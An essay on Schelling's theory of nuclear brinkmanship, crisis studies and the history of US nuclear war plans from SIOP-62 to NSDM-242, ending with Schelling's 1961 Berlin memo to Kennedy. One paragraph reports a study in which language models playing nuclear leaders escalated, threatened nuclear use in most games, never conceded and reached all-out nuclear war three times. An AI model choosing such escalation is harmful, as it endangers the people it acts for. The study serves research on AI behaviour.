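In the example each side knows the other's costs. Suppose instead that the challenger thinks giving way would cost the defender 10 when it would really cost 20. The defender will bear a risk of up to 2 per cent, which is more than the challenger is willing to create. The challenger raises the risk to 1.2 per cent, but the defender does not give way, so the challenger goes up to 1.5 per cent and stops. It has gained nothing, and both countries have risked destruction. If the defender also underestimates what giving way would cost the challenger, each waits for the other to give way while the danger grows.

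Errors about the risk itself can do more harm. If the challenger thinks a blockade carries a 1.2 per cent risk of nuclear war but the true risk is 12 per cent, each side faces an expected loss of 120 in a dispute over stakes of 10 and 15. If the defender thinks the risk is only 0.3 per cent, it stands firm. Nobody has the data to say how often a naval blockade leads to nuclear war, so no government could tell a 1 per cent risk from a 1.5 per cent one. Schelling accepted that neither the person on the slope nor the onlookers could be sure how great the danger was. His theory requires only that one side become frightened before the other, but then the result may depend as much on how easily each side is frightened as on what it has at stake.

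Beginning in 1987, the political scientist Robert Powell analysed crises of this kind mathematically. In his models two states take turns, and each can give way, attack, or escalate in a way that raises the risk of a war neither controls. Each state knows its own resolve but is unsure of the other's. If each also knew the other's resolve, the less resolved state would give way at once and there would be no crisis. In Powell's account, uncertainty about resolve makes a prolonged contest possible.

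He also found that the more resolved state does not always win. In a much simplified example, the defender still loses 10 by giving way, but it does not know whether the challenger is determined and would lose 15 by dropping the demand, or half-hearted and would lose only 5. If the defender refuses, a determined challenger takes a step that brings a 1.2 per cent risk of war, after which the defender gives way. A half-hearted challenger drops the demand, because it will not accept an expected loss of 12 from war to avoid a loss of 5. By refusing, the defender therefore loses nothing against a half-hearted challenger and about 22 against a determined one, made up of 12 for the risk of war and nearly 10 for then giving way. If the defender thinks the chance of facing a determined challenger is above about 46 per cent, it does better by conceding at once. A half-hearted challenger can then make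 the same demand and win, although the defender has twice as much at stake.

In these early models, a state could raise the risk of nuclear war without changing the military situation. In 2015 Powell published a model in which a state chooses how much force to use. More force improves its chances of winning if the fighting stays limited, but also makes escalation more likely. This model fits a war over Berlin or Taiwan better than Schelling's analogy of rocking a boat, because governments usually send troops to gain something as well as to frighten the enemy.

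### The Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the standard example of brinkmanship, and some of what happened fits the theory closely. As the political scientists Pauly and McDermott recount in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Kennedy's blockade raised the possibility of shooting at sea, and then other things went wrong. Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters that took off to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles, as standard alert procedures required. Radars that the Americans had hurriedly turned to face south gave false warnings of attack. Both U-2 incidents happened on 27 October, and the next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

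The timing does not prove that the incidents moved Khrushchev. He had already offered terms on 26 October, in a letter comparing the crisis to a knot that both sides were pulling tighter. The letter shows that he feared losing control, as Schelling would expect, but he wrote it before the worst accidents. On the evening of 27 October Kennedy also secretly promised to remove the missiles from Turkey, so Khrushchev's growing fear of war and the better offer came within hours of each other.

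On 27 October American ships dropped signalling charges near a Soviet submarine, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. This was one of the gravest dangers of the crisis, but it put no pressure on Kennedy because nobody in Washington recognised it. It therefore did not meet Schelling's definition of brinkmanship, which requires a recognizable risk.

The people involved also disagreed widely about the odds. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen reported that the president put the chance of war between one in three and even. Bundy later thought the risk of nuclear escalation might have been as high as one in a hundred. By the figures above, a one-in-three risk is worth running only to avoid a loss of more than 333, a third of the loss from a nuclear war. Either Kennedy placed an extraordinarily high value on removing the missiles, or he was not thinking of all-out nuclear war when he gave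 those odds, or he did not weigh risks as the calculation assumes.

### Counting crises and threats

Political scientists have also studied many crises together. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) used the theory of brinkmanship to ask whether having more nuclear weapons than its opponent helps a state to win. His reasoning follows from the critical-risk calculation. If the defender's larger arsenal could destroy many of the challenger's weapons before they were launched, the defender's loss from a war might fall from 1,000 to 500. The highest risk of war it would accept would then rise from 1 to 2 per cent, above the challenger's 1.5, and it would win. Kroenig's data covered 52 crisis "dyads", pairs of nuclear states that faced each other in a crisis. He found that states with nuclear superiority were more likely to win, even after he allowed for conventional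 strength and for which states get into crises.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), published in the same issue, reached a very different conclusion. They collected more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, each backed by military force, and found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. They argued that a compellent threat works when a state can seize what it wants or can punish refusal without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons do neither, because they destroy territory instead of capturing it and bring enormous harm on the state that uses them.

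The two sides then argued on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, Sechser and Fuhrmann pointed out that Kroenig's 52 dyads came from only 20 crises, in which the superior and inferior sides had prevailed at similar rates. A crisis involving several states supplies several dyads, so the 52 dyads contain much less information than 52 separate crises would. Higgins, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reran Kroenig's analysis and found that the result disappeared under other reasonable ways of classifying the cases and setting up the statistics. Kroenig had also substantially understated the uncertainty of his estimates.

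Sechser and Fuhrmann's result has a different weakness, which another contributor to Duck of Minerva illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose strong states demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 per cent, and both succeed half the time. Strong states then get 45 per cent on average and weak states get 15, even though their success rates are equal. If nuclear states make bolder demands because they have the bomb, equal success rates could hide an advantage. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for selection, but a statistical correction can't easily account for demands that nobody made.

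Classifying the cases can also be a matter of judgment. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, on Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley used the Cuban missile crisis to show how much a case's classification depends on which state a researcher labels the challenger. The United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles, but the Soviet Union had changed the situation by sending them.

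Later work has not settled the dispute. Suh, in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* (2022), used new data on arsenals and found that a larger arsenal did not make a nuclear opponent less likely to start a crisis. Downes and Glaser, in *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), found that 30 per cent of nuclear attempts at compellence succeeded. They think both camps have neglected how states come to be in a crisis. When a crisis builds up gradually, a state that sees itself outmatched can back out early, so the states that remain are fairly equal and nobody can predict the winner from their arsenals. When a threat comes as a surprise, the weaker state has had no chance to back out, and Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, expect the balance of nuclear forces to matter.

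Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, suggest that researchers disagree partly because they group different kinds of crisis together. Crises differ in how hard they are to control and in whether a state may be tempted to use nuclear weapons first. Brinkmanship in Schelling's sense should matter most in crises that are hard to control and in which neither side gains by striking first.

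These studies test Schelling's theory only indirectly. They record who had nuclear weapons, how many, and who won, but not how much risk the leaders created or how much their opponents perceived. Sechser and Fuhrmann acknowledged this in the blog exchange, where they said they were disputing the claim that nuclear weapons help even without explicit brinkmanship. Schelling's theory also does not require nuclear superiority to make a difference. In its basic version, both sides would suffer equally in a war, and the side with more at stake wins the confrontation.

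### Leaders under pressure

Powell raised a deeper problem in 1985, before he published his models. If a missile goes off by mistake, somebody still has to order a nuclear reply for a nuclear war to start, and that order is as irrational as the all-out attack that nobody believed would be carried out in the first place. If both leaders are rational and keep control of their forces, Powell wrote, "there is nothing to be left to chance".

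Pauly and McDermott accept that leaders still choose whether to escalate, but deny that they can be relied on to choose rationally. They describe three ways chance enters a crisis. An accident may force a leader to decide quickly with poor information. A leader may lose control of himself through anger or panic, or misread a warning. He may also lose control of others, such as a local commander or an enemy who reacts more violently than he expected. They would replace Schelling's smooth slope with a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge down, hurt but still able to decide whether to climb back or jump. In their account, the opponent is afraid because he doesn't know what a hurt and angry person will do.

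This answers Powell well, but it makes brinkmanship look less useful as a tactic. Pauly and McDermott cite experiments in which angry people took more risks and frightened people took fewer. A challenger who raises the risk of war hopes to frighten the defender. If he angers the defender instead, the defender will see less danger in the same situation and may stand firm at a risk that should have made him yield. Leaders also tend to overestimate how much they control events and how united their opponents are. A leader who does both will underestimate the chance of an accident on his own side and mistake the other side's accidents for deliberate attacks. McDermott (2026) adds that hypersonic missiles and artificial intelligence may make such errors more dangerous, partly by increasing time pressure.

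Nixon's secret alert of October 1969 shows how a leader can misjudge his audience. The alert carried real risk, since two of the B-52s flew so close together that a later Air Force report called the operation unsafe. But Nguyen Co Thach, a North Vietnamese diplomat, told Kimball in 1994 that Hanoi had seen through Nixon's attempt to seem unpredictable. Thach said Nixon's "big stick" was getting smaller because American troops were leaving Vietnam.

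Pauly and McDermott illustrate their theory with examples but do not test it. Many of the examples come from long before nuclear weapons, including the sack of Antwerp by unpaid Spanish soldiers in 1576. They don't compare crises in which leaders lost their tempers with crises in which leaders stayed calm. No leader in a nuclear crisis has yet ordered a nuclear attack, whatever they felt at the time.

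In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn both players announced an intention and separately chose an action from a list running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne could therefore score how closely each player's actions matched its announcements and how credible and resolute its opponent judged it to be, which are central concepts in Schelling's work. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player was told it was an accident. Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95 per cent of the games. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, once by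 choice and twice because the accident rule substituted it for an already extreme choice. The games show how these models behave under these rules, and that players who discuss credibility fluently can still fail to frighten each other into compromise. They can't show what human leaders would do, because the models had no cities or families to lose and may have learned to talk about resolve from books by Schelling and his readers.

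### Whether leaders manipulate risk or avoid it

The main objection to Schelling's theory is that leaders in a crisis try to get rid of uncontrolled risk rather than use it as a tool. Kennedy's conduct supports this. In the Cuban missile crisis he chose a blockade over an air strike, and when a U-2 was shot down he held back the retaliation he and his advisers had planned. Four months before the crisis he had ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe to prevent their unauthorised use. Pauly and McDermott note that leaders have generally resisted handing control of nuclear weapons down to their commanders, although that would be an obvious way to leave something to chance. Explicit nuclear threats are also rare, according to *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book. *Threading the Needle* (2025) finds that nuclear powers in a crisis have often threatened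 each other with conventional forces, which they can control more easily.

The best reply is that a leader can create a risk and still try to limit it. Schelling wanted to keep the chance of all-out war "within moderate limits above zero". Kennedy could have avoided the risk of a clash at sea by letting the Soviet missiles stay, but he chose the blockade knowing that it might lead to shooting. Conventional threats also fit the theory, since Schelling thought much of their force came from the chance that a limited war would spread. Some leaders have said explicitly that they wanted the enemy to feel this risk. Pauly and McDermott quote an October 1961 letter in which Kennedy told General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, that the Soviet government must be made to realise "the great risks of escalation to nuclear war". Schelling had gone further that summer and proposed using a few nuclear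 weapons as a demonstration, but Nitze feared this would tempt the Soviet Union into an all-out strike.

This reply makes the theory hard to refute, because it allows the theory to fit both a daring president and a cautious one. A sharper test is whether leaders who had a safer and a riskier way to apply the same pressure ever preferred the riskier one because of the risk. Kennedy's choice of the blockade over the air strike counts against this. Nixon's alert is a clear case in favour, although it failed to achieve its aim.

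One of Schelling's two ideas could be wrong and the other right. The objection applies directly to brinkmanship, which is deliberate by definition, and there is little evidence that leaders have practised it often or well. But Schelling also argued that a crisis between nuclear powers carries a risk of war whether or not anyone means to exploit it, and that this risk restrains both sides. Khrushchev's letter about the knot is good evidence that he, at least, felt that risk.

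## Who wrote the war plans: generals, RAND analysts and Schelling, 1950–1974

A president who wants to threaten a limited step towards nuclear war needs a military plan for that step. In the spring of 1961, Kennedy's only plan for nuclear war called for a single enormous attack. Air Force officers had written most of it, and for the next thirteen years civilian officials and advisers tried to divide it into smaller parts.

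### The generals' plan

John Foster Dulles announced massive retaliation in January 1954. LeMay's Strategic Air Command (SAC) was to carry it out, and had about 1,500 jet bombers by the time he left in 1957. Military planning papers defined "general war" as any armed conflict in which American and Soviet forces were "overtly and directly engaged". Field recounts that the Army tried in 1958 to limit the term to wars that threatened national survival, but the Air Force blocked the change. A firefight on the road to Berlin could therefore have counted as general war, for which the plan was an all-out nuclear attack.

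By 1960 the Navy and the commanders in Europe and the Pacific had their own nuclear weapons. They planned about half of the scheduled strikes and often chose the same targets as the Strategic Air Command. In November 1958 the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret staff that worked through imaginary nuclear wars for the National Security Council, had briefed Eisenhower on an attack that included every city of more than 25,000 people. He thought the damage about right, but did not want to "require a 100 per cent pulverization of the Soviet Union". He then ordered a study of which kinds of target mattered most, and the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) traces the first joint war plan to that study. The staff compared attacks on military targets, on cities and industry, and on an "optimum mix" of both. It preferred the mix,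 and Eisenhower approved it in February 1960.

The Air Force made sure that SAC would do the planning. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, the Air Force officer Glenn Kent recalls advising his superiors to stop seeking control of the Navy's Polaris missile submarines, which the other services would resist. He told them to press instead for a single integrated operational plan, or SIOP, written by a joint staff at SAC's headquarters in Omaha. General Thomas Power, LeMay's successor, ran that staff, and most of its members came from SAC. The staff began with more than 80,000 possible targets, cut the list to 3,729 installations, and covered these with 1,060 aim points, since one bomb could destroy several neighbouring installations. The plan, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961.

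An alert force could leave within minutes of a warning. The full force needed at least fourteen hours to get ready.

| SIOP-62 | Alert force | Full force |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (counts vary) | 1,459 to 1,706 | 3,267 to 3,423 |
| Explosive power | 2,164 megatons | 7,847 megatons |
| Share of Soviet population killed | 37% | 54% |
| Soviet and Chinese deaths, by another estimate | 175 million | 285 million |

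The megatonnage and the totals of 175 and 285 million come from Field. The totals count only deaths from blast and leave out Eastern Europe. The percentages come from a Joint Chiefs' report of June 1961, described in Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). The figure of 108 million does not match the Chiefs' own percentage, which gives about 117 million. The Chiefs also expected a full attack to kill 2.6 million people in Poland and 104 million in China, which might have had no part in the war.

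The planners needed so many weapons partly because they wanted to be nearly certain of destroying each target. If each weapon has a 60 per cent chance of arriving and destroying its target, two weapons give an 84 per cent chance of destroying it, three about 94 per cent and four about 97 per cent. A planner who wants 90 per cent assurance must therefore send three weapons, and one who wants 95 per cent must send four. SIOP-62 called for 95 per cent assurance against targets that directly threatened the United States. By April 1961 the planners had assigned 1,706 weapons to the alert force's 725 aim points. According to the National Security Archive, a Russian city the size of Nagasaki, which one bomb of about 20 kilotons had devastated in 1945, would have received three 80-kiloton weapons.

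Eisenhower reportedly said the plan frightened the devil out of him. His science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, thought it far too destructive, and Army and Navy commanders worried about fallout on their own troops and allied countries. General Power decided to continue as before.

In September 1961 the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole". Its fourteen options differed mainly in how long the forces had to prepare. In their briefing, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962* (1961), the Chiefs said Kennedy could order SAC to spare the cities, but advised against it. About 800 of some 1,000 aim points were military, and many of these were close to cities. Fallout would kill many millions in any case, and Soviet commanders under attack might not notice that the Americans were holding back. Sparing cities therefore had "little practical meaning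 as a humanitarian measure". This was a serious objection to everything the civilians were about to propose, and they never fully answered it.

Officers of the command LeMay had built, rather than LeMay himself, produced SIOP-62 using that command's methods. No civilian adviser influenced the target list as clearly as he did. He had less influence over the choice of weapons. He dismissed intercontinental missiles as "political and psychological weapons", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White vs. LeMay*, and wanted the money for his bombers, but the government bought the missiles that von Neumann's committee had recommended.

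### Nitze, Wohlstetter and Kahn

Paul Nitze's greatest effect was on the size of the budget. NSC-68 put no price on the rearmament it called for, and Truman held back until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Defence spending then more than tripled in three years. The Korean War would have raised spending even without Nitze, but much of the money went to bombers, bombs and divisions in Europe that had little to do with Korea. NSC-68 had made the case for these before the war began, so Nitze may well have influenced the kind of rearmament the country undertook.

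He had less success with the Gaither report, which he helped to write for Eisenhower in the autumn of 1957. The Gaither committee wanted about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters and other defences. Eisenhower refused most of it, though he sped up missile production and put more bombers on alert. But the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik a month before the report arrived, and Congress was demanding much the same.

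Nitze led a team that advised Kennedy on defence before the inauguration, and then became an assistant secretary of defense. His team considered whether the United States should seek the ability to win a nuclear war or settle for forces that could always retaliate. It recommended the retaliatory force with "some admixture" of the ability to win. His staff then drafted the military sections of a new national security policy. Officials argued over successive drafts for two years, and Kennedy never approved one, as the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* recounts.

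Albert Wohlstetter changed how the government judged its forces. From 1951 he and three RAND colleagues studied where SAC should base its bombers. SAC planned to send many of them to overseas bases in a crisis, and the team calculated that a fairly small Soviet attack could destroy most of them there. They recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign bases mainly for refuelling. The Air Force adopted much of this, although SAC was already buying tankers that would make it less dependent on foreign bases. LeMay never accepted the broader warning about surprise attack. According to Field, LeMay trusted secret flights over the Soviet Union to warn him in time to get his bombers into the air.

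Wohlstetter took the warning to the public in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", an article in Foreign Affairs in January 1959. He argued that owning nuclear weapons did not guarantee the ability to retaliate. Bombers or missiles had to survive an attack, receive orders, reach enemy territory, get past its defences and destroy their targets. A weapon with an 80 per cent chance of completing each of these five steps has about a one-in-three chance of completing them all. In the RAND paper *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) also questioned whether a threat to kill some ten million Russians would be enough to deter a war. They thanked Kaufmann and Schelling, among many others, for advice.

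Two years later McNamara applied the same test to the budget. In February 1961 he brought five Polaris submarines forward by ten months, and he expanded Polaris production before that of the Air Force's Minuteman missile because submarines were hard to attack. Wohlstetter had done more than anyone to make survival the test of a good weapon, and he probably had more effect on the forces than any other RAND analyst. He can't take credit for the submarines themselves, which the Navy had been building since the mid-1950s for its own reasons.

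Herman Kahn was the most famous of the RAND strategists but had the least influence on the war plans. In *On Thermonuclear War* he argued that some nuclear wars would be much worse than others, and that preparation could make a war less destructive. In one table he estimated that the economy would need a year to recover from two million deaths and a hundred years to recover from 160 million. The policy that followed most directly from his argument was civil defence. The Kennedy administration approved a large shelter programme, but Congress would not pay for it. To illustrate the extreme form of an inflexible threat, Kahn also imagined a "doomsday machine" that would automatically destroy the world if the Soviet Union crossed a certain line. Field thinks SIOP-62 came close to being such a machine.

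### Counterforce and the Polaris submarines

SAC already aimed at military targets. William Kaufmann's version of counterforce also required the first American strikes to avoid cities and the United States to keep a protected reserve of weapons. The Soviet government would then have a reason to spare American cities, because it would still have cities of its own to lose. In Schelling's theory, too, the threat works only together with a promise to hold back.

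The Air Force disliked the idea. In June 1958 its chief of staff, General Thomas White, complained of a "preoccupation with niceties in nuclear warfare" that would delight the Kremlin. Two years later he gave counterforce weak support.

Field sees no sign that anything written at RAND changed White's mind, and credits the change to the Polaris submarines. In 1959 the Navy argued that being able to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet population centres was enough to deter a war, and that 45 Polaris submarines could come close to doing this, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce*. If the government had accepted this argument, it would have needed far fewer bombers and land-based missiles. But the early Polaris missiles were too inaccurate to hit much besides cities, so a strategy of attacking military forces gave the Air Force a job the Navy could not do.

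The timing fits this explanation well, and White had an obvious motive, but his support was not decisive. SAC still opposed the policy after the Air Force had a reason to want it. When Kaufmann briefed Power in the winter of 1961, Power reportedly told him that if two Americans and one Russian were left at the end, "we win". Kaufmann replied that they had better be a man and a woman, and Power walked out.

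McNamara imposed counterforce, and rivalry with the Navy does not explain his decision, since he was buying Polaris submarines faster than Eisenhower had planned. As Li notes, he had hired many civilian strategists from RAND. In May 1961 his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, sent the Joint Chiefs a memorandum asking for selective options and reserve forces. Ellsberg had drafted it while working in Nitze's office. McNamara's requests followed RAND's reasoning, though the Air Force's leaders probably stopped resisting counterforce because they were competing with the Navy.

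### SIOP-63 and assured destruction

The Joint Chiefs put much of McNamara's request into their instructions for the next plan. SIOP-63 took effect on 1 August 1962 and had three tasks: destroying nuclear forces, destroying other military forces, and destroying cities and industry. The first two excluded targets in urban areas. The planners combined the tasks into five options, two of them for preemptive attack. They also set aside a reserve, and the president could exclude whole countries from attack.

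Kaufmann drafted the speech in which McNamara explained the new thinking to NATO ministers in Athens in May 1962. McNamara gave a public version at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June, and it became known as the "no cities" speech. Kaufmann's ideas went into the target plan as well as the speeches, and they seem to have made a difference. The idea of sparing cities in order to bargain over them came from civilians. Kistiakowsky and the Navy had also wanted to change SIOP-62, but mainly to reduce the destruction and fallout.

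In practice the change was much smaller than the speeches suggested. The new instructions still required a 90 per cent chance of severe damage to nuclear sites, and significant damage to 70 per cent of the floor space in the hundred largest Soviet and Chinese cities. Burr (2007) reports in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* that planners assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area. SAC's historians wrote that nobody could know whether the Soviet Union would accept McNamara's reasoning. They also doubted that a president could control a selective attack, because his communications would probably not survive the opening strikes. The Air Force at first refused to reprogram its Minuteman missiles for flexible targeting, and agreed only after the Pentagon withheld the funds for a month.

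McNamara soon moved away from counterforce. An Air Force that had to destroy every Soviet missile could always ask for more weapons, and SAC wanted 10,000 Minutemen. Such a force might also tempt its owner to attack first. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), by the White House aide Carl Kaysen, had proposed planning for a limited first strike. Even before the Ann Arbor speech, McNamara wrote on a memorandum that relative military position after a nuclear war meant little to him when each side could destroy the other's civilisation.

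By 1963 McNamara was stressing assured destruction, the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy a set share of the Soviet Union, which Field gives as a quarter of its population and half of its industry. He could use this standard to decide when the United States had enough weapons. By the Pentagon's later calculations, 400 one-megaton bombs would kill about 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy about three-quarters of its industry. Using 400 more would kill a further 9 per cent of the population and destroy almost no additional industry. McNamara had already proposed 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles in the autumn of 1961, when he still favoured counterforce, so assured destruction did not determine the size of the American force, though it helped him defend those totals.

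Nor did it change the targets. McNamara wrote in 1963 that his calculation was "not a reflection of our actual targeting doctrine". SIOP-63 remained the model for American war plans until the mid-1970s. The five options in force in 1971, which Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, sets out, still followed its three tasks:

| Option in 1971 | Weapons | Installations |
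|---|---|---|
| Preemptive: nuclear forces outside cities | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Preemptive: all military forces outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Preemptive: all military forces, cities and industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory: all military forces, cities and industry | 4,000 | 6,400 |
| Retaliatory: all military forces outside cities | 3,200 | 2,100 |

The smallest of these options used about as many weapons as all of SIOP-62, although many of the later weapons were smaller missile warheads. American officers were still planning to attack both enemy forces and cities, though people who knew only McNamara's public statements would have thought that the United States had given up counterforce for the threat to destroy cities.

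### Schelling and the 1963 study of ending a war

Schelling knew most of these men, but Field finds it hard to identify his "footprints" in the targeting debates. Schelling wrote no part of any SIOP, and his theory did not clearly favour one plan over another. SIOP-63, with its options and its reserve, suits his view of war as bargaining. But a reader could also use his ideas about commitment to defend SIOP-62, because a president with only one plan resembles the driver who has thrown away his steering wheel.

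The historian Marc Trachtenberg describes Schelling in 1960 as "being pulled in both directions" on counterforce. It allowed a war to grow by stages, which Schelling favoured, but an enemy who expects to lose his missiles has a reason to fire them first. Schelling eventually preferred a controlled campaign against cities, which would spare the enemy's weapons and give the enemy time to bargain for his remaining cities. Some of Schelling's colleagues found this cruel or bizarre, and no American plan adopted it.

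Schelling's clearest contribution to official planning was a study of how to end a nuclear war. Field writes that he directed the interdepartmental group behind it. Goodby (2013), a State Department official who served on the study team, writes instead that Schelling persuaded Bundy and Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, to commission the study soon after the Cuban missile crisis, and that a mainly military team from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee wrote it. Goodby's account of who wrote the study deserves more weight because he was there. Even in that account, Schelling was responsible for getting the government to study the question, apparently for the first time.

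The team finished its 79-page report, *The Management and Termination of War with the Soviet Union*, on 15 November 1963. The team examined three ways a war might begin: an all-out Soviet attack, an American preemptive strike on Soviet nuclear forces, and a conventional war in Europe or Asia that grew into a limited nuclear one. For each, they asked whether the two governments could stop on terms the United States would accept. Burr (2000), in *U.S. Planning for War in Europe, 1963-64*, shows that the team built these scenarios from the options already in SIOP-63. In one, American leaders order a limited attack on nuclear forces and try to keep damage to cities low.

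The team recommended better communications, more careful planning and more discriminating weapons. But it thought that in an all-out, "nation-killing" Soviet attack, attempts to manage the war or negotiate an end to it were unlikely to succeed, and that the military must not let them weaken its ability to destroy the Soviet Union. The military staff had accepted Schelling's question but put retaliation ahead of bargaining in the worst case. Colonel William Smith, who summarised a late draft for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, found the recommendations unsurprising. He warned that some readers might object that the report "makes the unreal seem possible".

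The study does not seem to have changed the war plan. McNamara did not systematically try again to restructure the SIOP, and by early 1965 he had persuaded President Johnson to abolish the Net Evaluation Subcommittee. Schelling had access to the officials who mattered, and they took up his question, but there is no evidence that they changed a target or an option because of the study's findings.

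### The limited options of 1974

Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger heard their first SIOP briefing on 27 January 1969, a week after the inauguration. Kissinger thought no enemy would believe that a president would carry out the attacks in the plan during a crisis over Europe or the Middle East. He began asking the Pentagon for smaller options but received very little for three years.

RAND and the Air Force were already studying selective nuclear strikes in the NU-OPTS project. In 1969 General Richard Yudkin, one of its main supporters, argued that both governments would resist launching all their weapons even after some had exploded. But in 1973 the head of SAC doubted that the Soviet Union would regard any attack of more than "a few missiles" as limited. A Pentagon study had found that American command centres were unlikely to survive long enough to conduct a limited nuclear war.

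The new policy began in the Pentagon in 1972, when Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked John Foster, the department's head of research, to review the war plans. Foster's panel proposed adding "selective" and "limited" options to the existing major attacks, in the hope of stopping a war early. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) traces the panel's work through a second study in 1973 to National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which Nixon signed on 17 January 1974. The memorandum ordered a wide range of limited options that would show an enemy both how serious the situation was and a "desire to exercise restraint". Planners completed the first SIOP under the new policy in early 1976, but usable limited options took several more years.

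Using a few weapons to make an enemy fear what comes next, while giving him a reason to stop, is recognisably Schelling's idea. He had recommended something similar to Kennedy in 1961, and Kissinger had been his colleague at Harvard. But Kissinger had himself argued for limited nuclear war in a 1957 book, three years before *The Strategy of Conflict*. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense after whom the policy became known as the Schlesinger Doctrine, came from RAND, where analysts had discussed such options for more than a decade. Burr traces the policy through Kissinger, Laird, Foster, the Air Force and RAND without mentioning Schelling. The case for Schelling's influence fails Skinner's test, because the men who wrote NSDM-242 could easily have found the idea elsewhere.

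They also did not fully share Schelling's reasoning. He thought that a small nuclear strike would work by raising the danger of a larger war, regardless of what it destroyed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *“Too Mild a Nuclear Option”?*, when Kissinger saw the first limited options in 1974, he complained that many were "too timid". Kissinger thought a strike had to have a decisive military effect, since a mild one might only encourage the enemy to continue or to answer in kind.

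## The Berlin crisis of 1961: Schelling's memo to Kennedy

In July 1961, thirteen years before Kissinger complained about timid nuclear options, Schelling advised Kennedy to be ready to fire a few nuclear weapons for the fear they would cause. He argued this in a short paper called "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis", which Kennedy read within three weeks. None of Schelling's other advice can be traced to the White House as clearly.

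Khrushchev first threatened the Western position in West Berlin in November 1958. He renewed the threat when he met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, saying that by the end of the year he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany, which would then control the routes into the city. The Western powers had no good military answer. A relief force would have to attack across East Germany against much larger armies. Western aircraft had supplied the city for eleven months during the Soviet blockade of 1948–49, but an airlift works only if the other side doesn't shoot. According to AICGS's *Alliance Relations and Berlin* (2021), the plans made in the crisis that began in 1958 moved quickly from small probes along the road to all-out war, because planners thought a limited war with the Soviet Union was impossible. One probe under discussion in November 1961 called for 120 men in 27 vehicles, including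 a bulldozer. If Soviet forces stopped such a convoy and then destroyed a division sent after it, Kennedy would have had to choose between giving up the city and ordering the all-out attack in SIOP-62.

### What Schelling proposed

Schelling's paper, dated 5 July, was about what to do at that point. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, it advised Kennedy to send a small force down the autobahn if the Soviet Union closed the road. If the force met resistance, he should use a small number of nuclear weapons while sending messages to Moscow and visibly holding back the rest.

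Schelling reached this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Soviet leaders would not believe an early threat of all-out war. He also found it hard to imagine the United States stopping after it had lost a conventional battle. The remaining option was a campaign with the nuclear weapons that American forces in Europe kept for use against troops, bridges and airfields, and he did not think that would help either. Such a campaign, he wrote, would either pause or "blow up into general war", in which case it would have served little purpose. If it paused, the outcome would presumably depend on what each government feared would happen next, and hardly at all on how many tanks had been destroyed.

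He therefore wanted Kennedy to choose weapons and targets for their effect on Soviet minds. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's ideas, quotes the central passages, in which he describes a contest "of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining" and calls the target's destruction "incidental to the message the detonation conveys". He thought the difference between one weapon and a thousand lay in what the two governments would conclude about each other's intentions and about how the war might be fought or ended. The essay takes him to mean that the United States should be ready to explode a weapon on Soviet territory with no military aim.

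Here Schelling applied the theory of shared risk to an actual city, and he saw at least one of the difficulties. He expected the Soviet Union to fire back, because he did not think it would "allow a precedent for US unilateral use of nuclears". He also thought that Soviet leaders might make the first selective strike. Because there would be little time once an exchange began, he asked for "imaginative advance exploration" of Soviet replies, both nuclear and verbal, and of how to interpret them. He said less about how the exchange would end. His own argument about focal points implies that neither side would have an obvious place to stop once either had used a nuclear weapon.

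### How the paper reached Kennedy

On Friday 21 July, Bundy sent Kennedy weekend reading with a covering *Memorandum for the President* (1961). Schelling's paper was the eleventh of twelve items. Bundy called it "very intelligent" and told Kennedy that if he found it at all persuasive, he would want to start work on these problems in the Defense Department, where there was "still a hideous jump between conventional warfare and a single massive all-out blast".

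Kennedy read the paper that weekend at his family's house in Hyannis Port, Massachusetts, while preparing a broadcast on Berlin. Bundy later noted on the document that it had made a "deep impression" on Kennedy.

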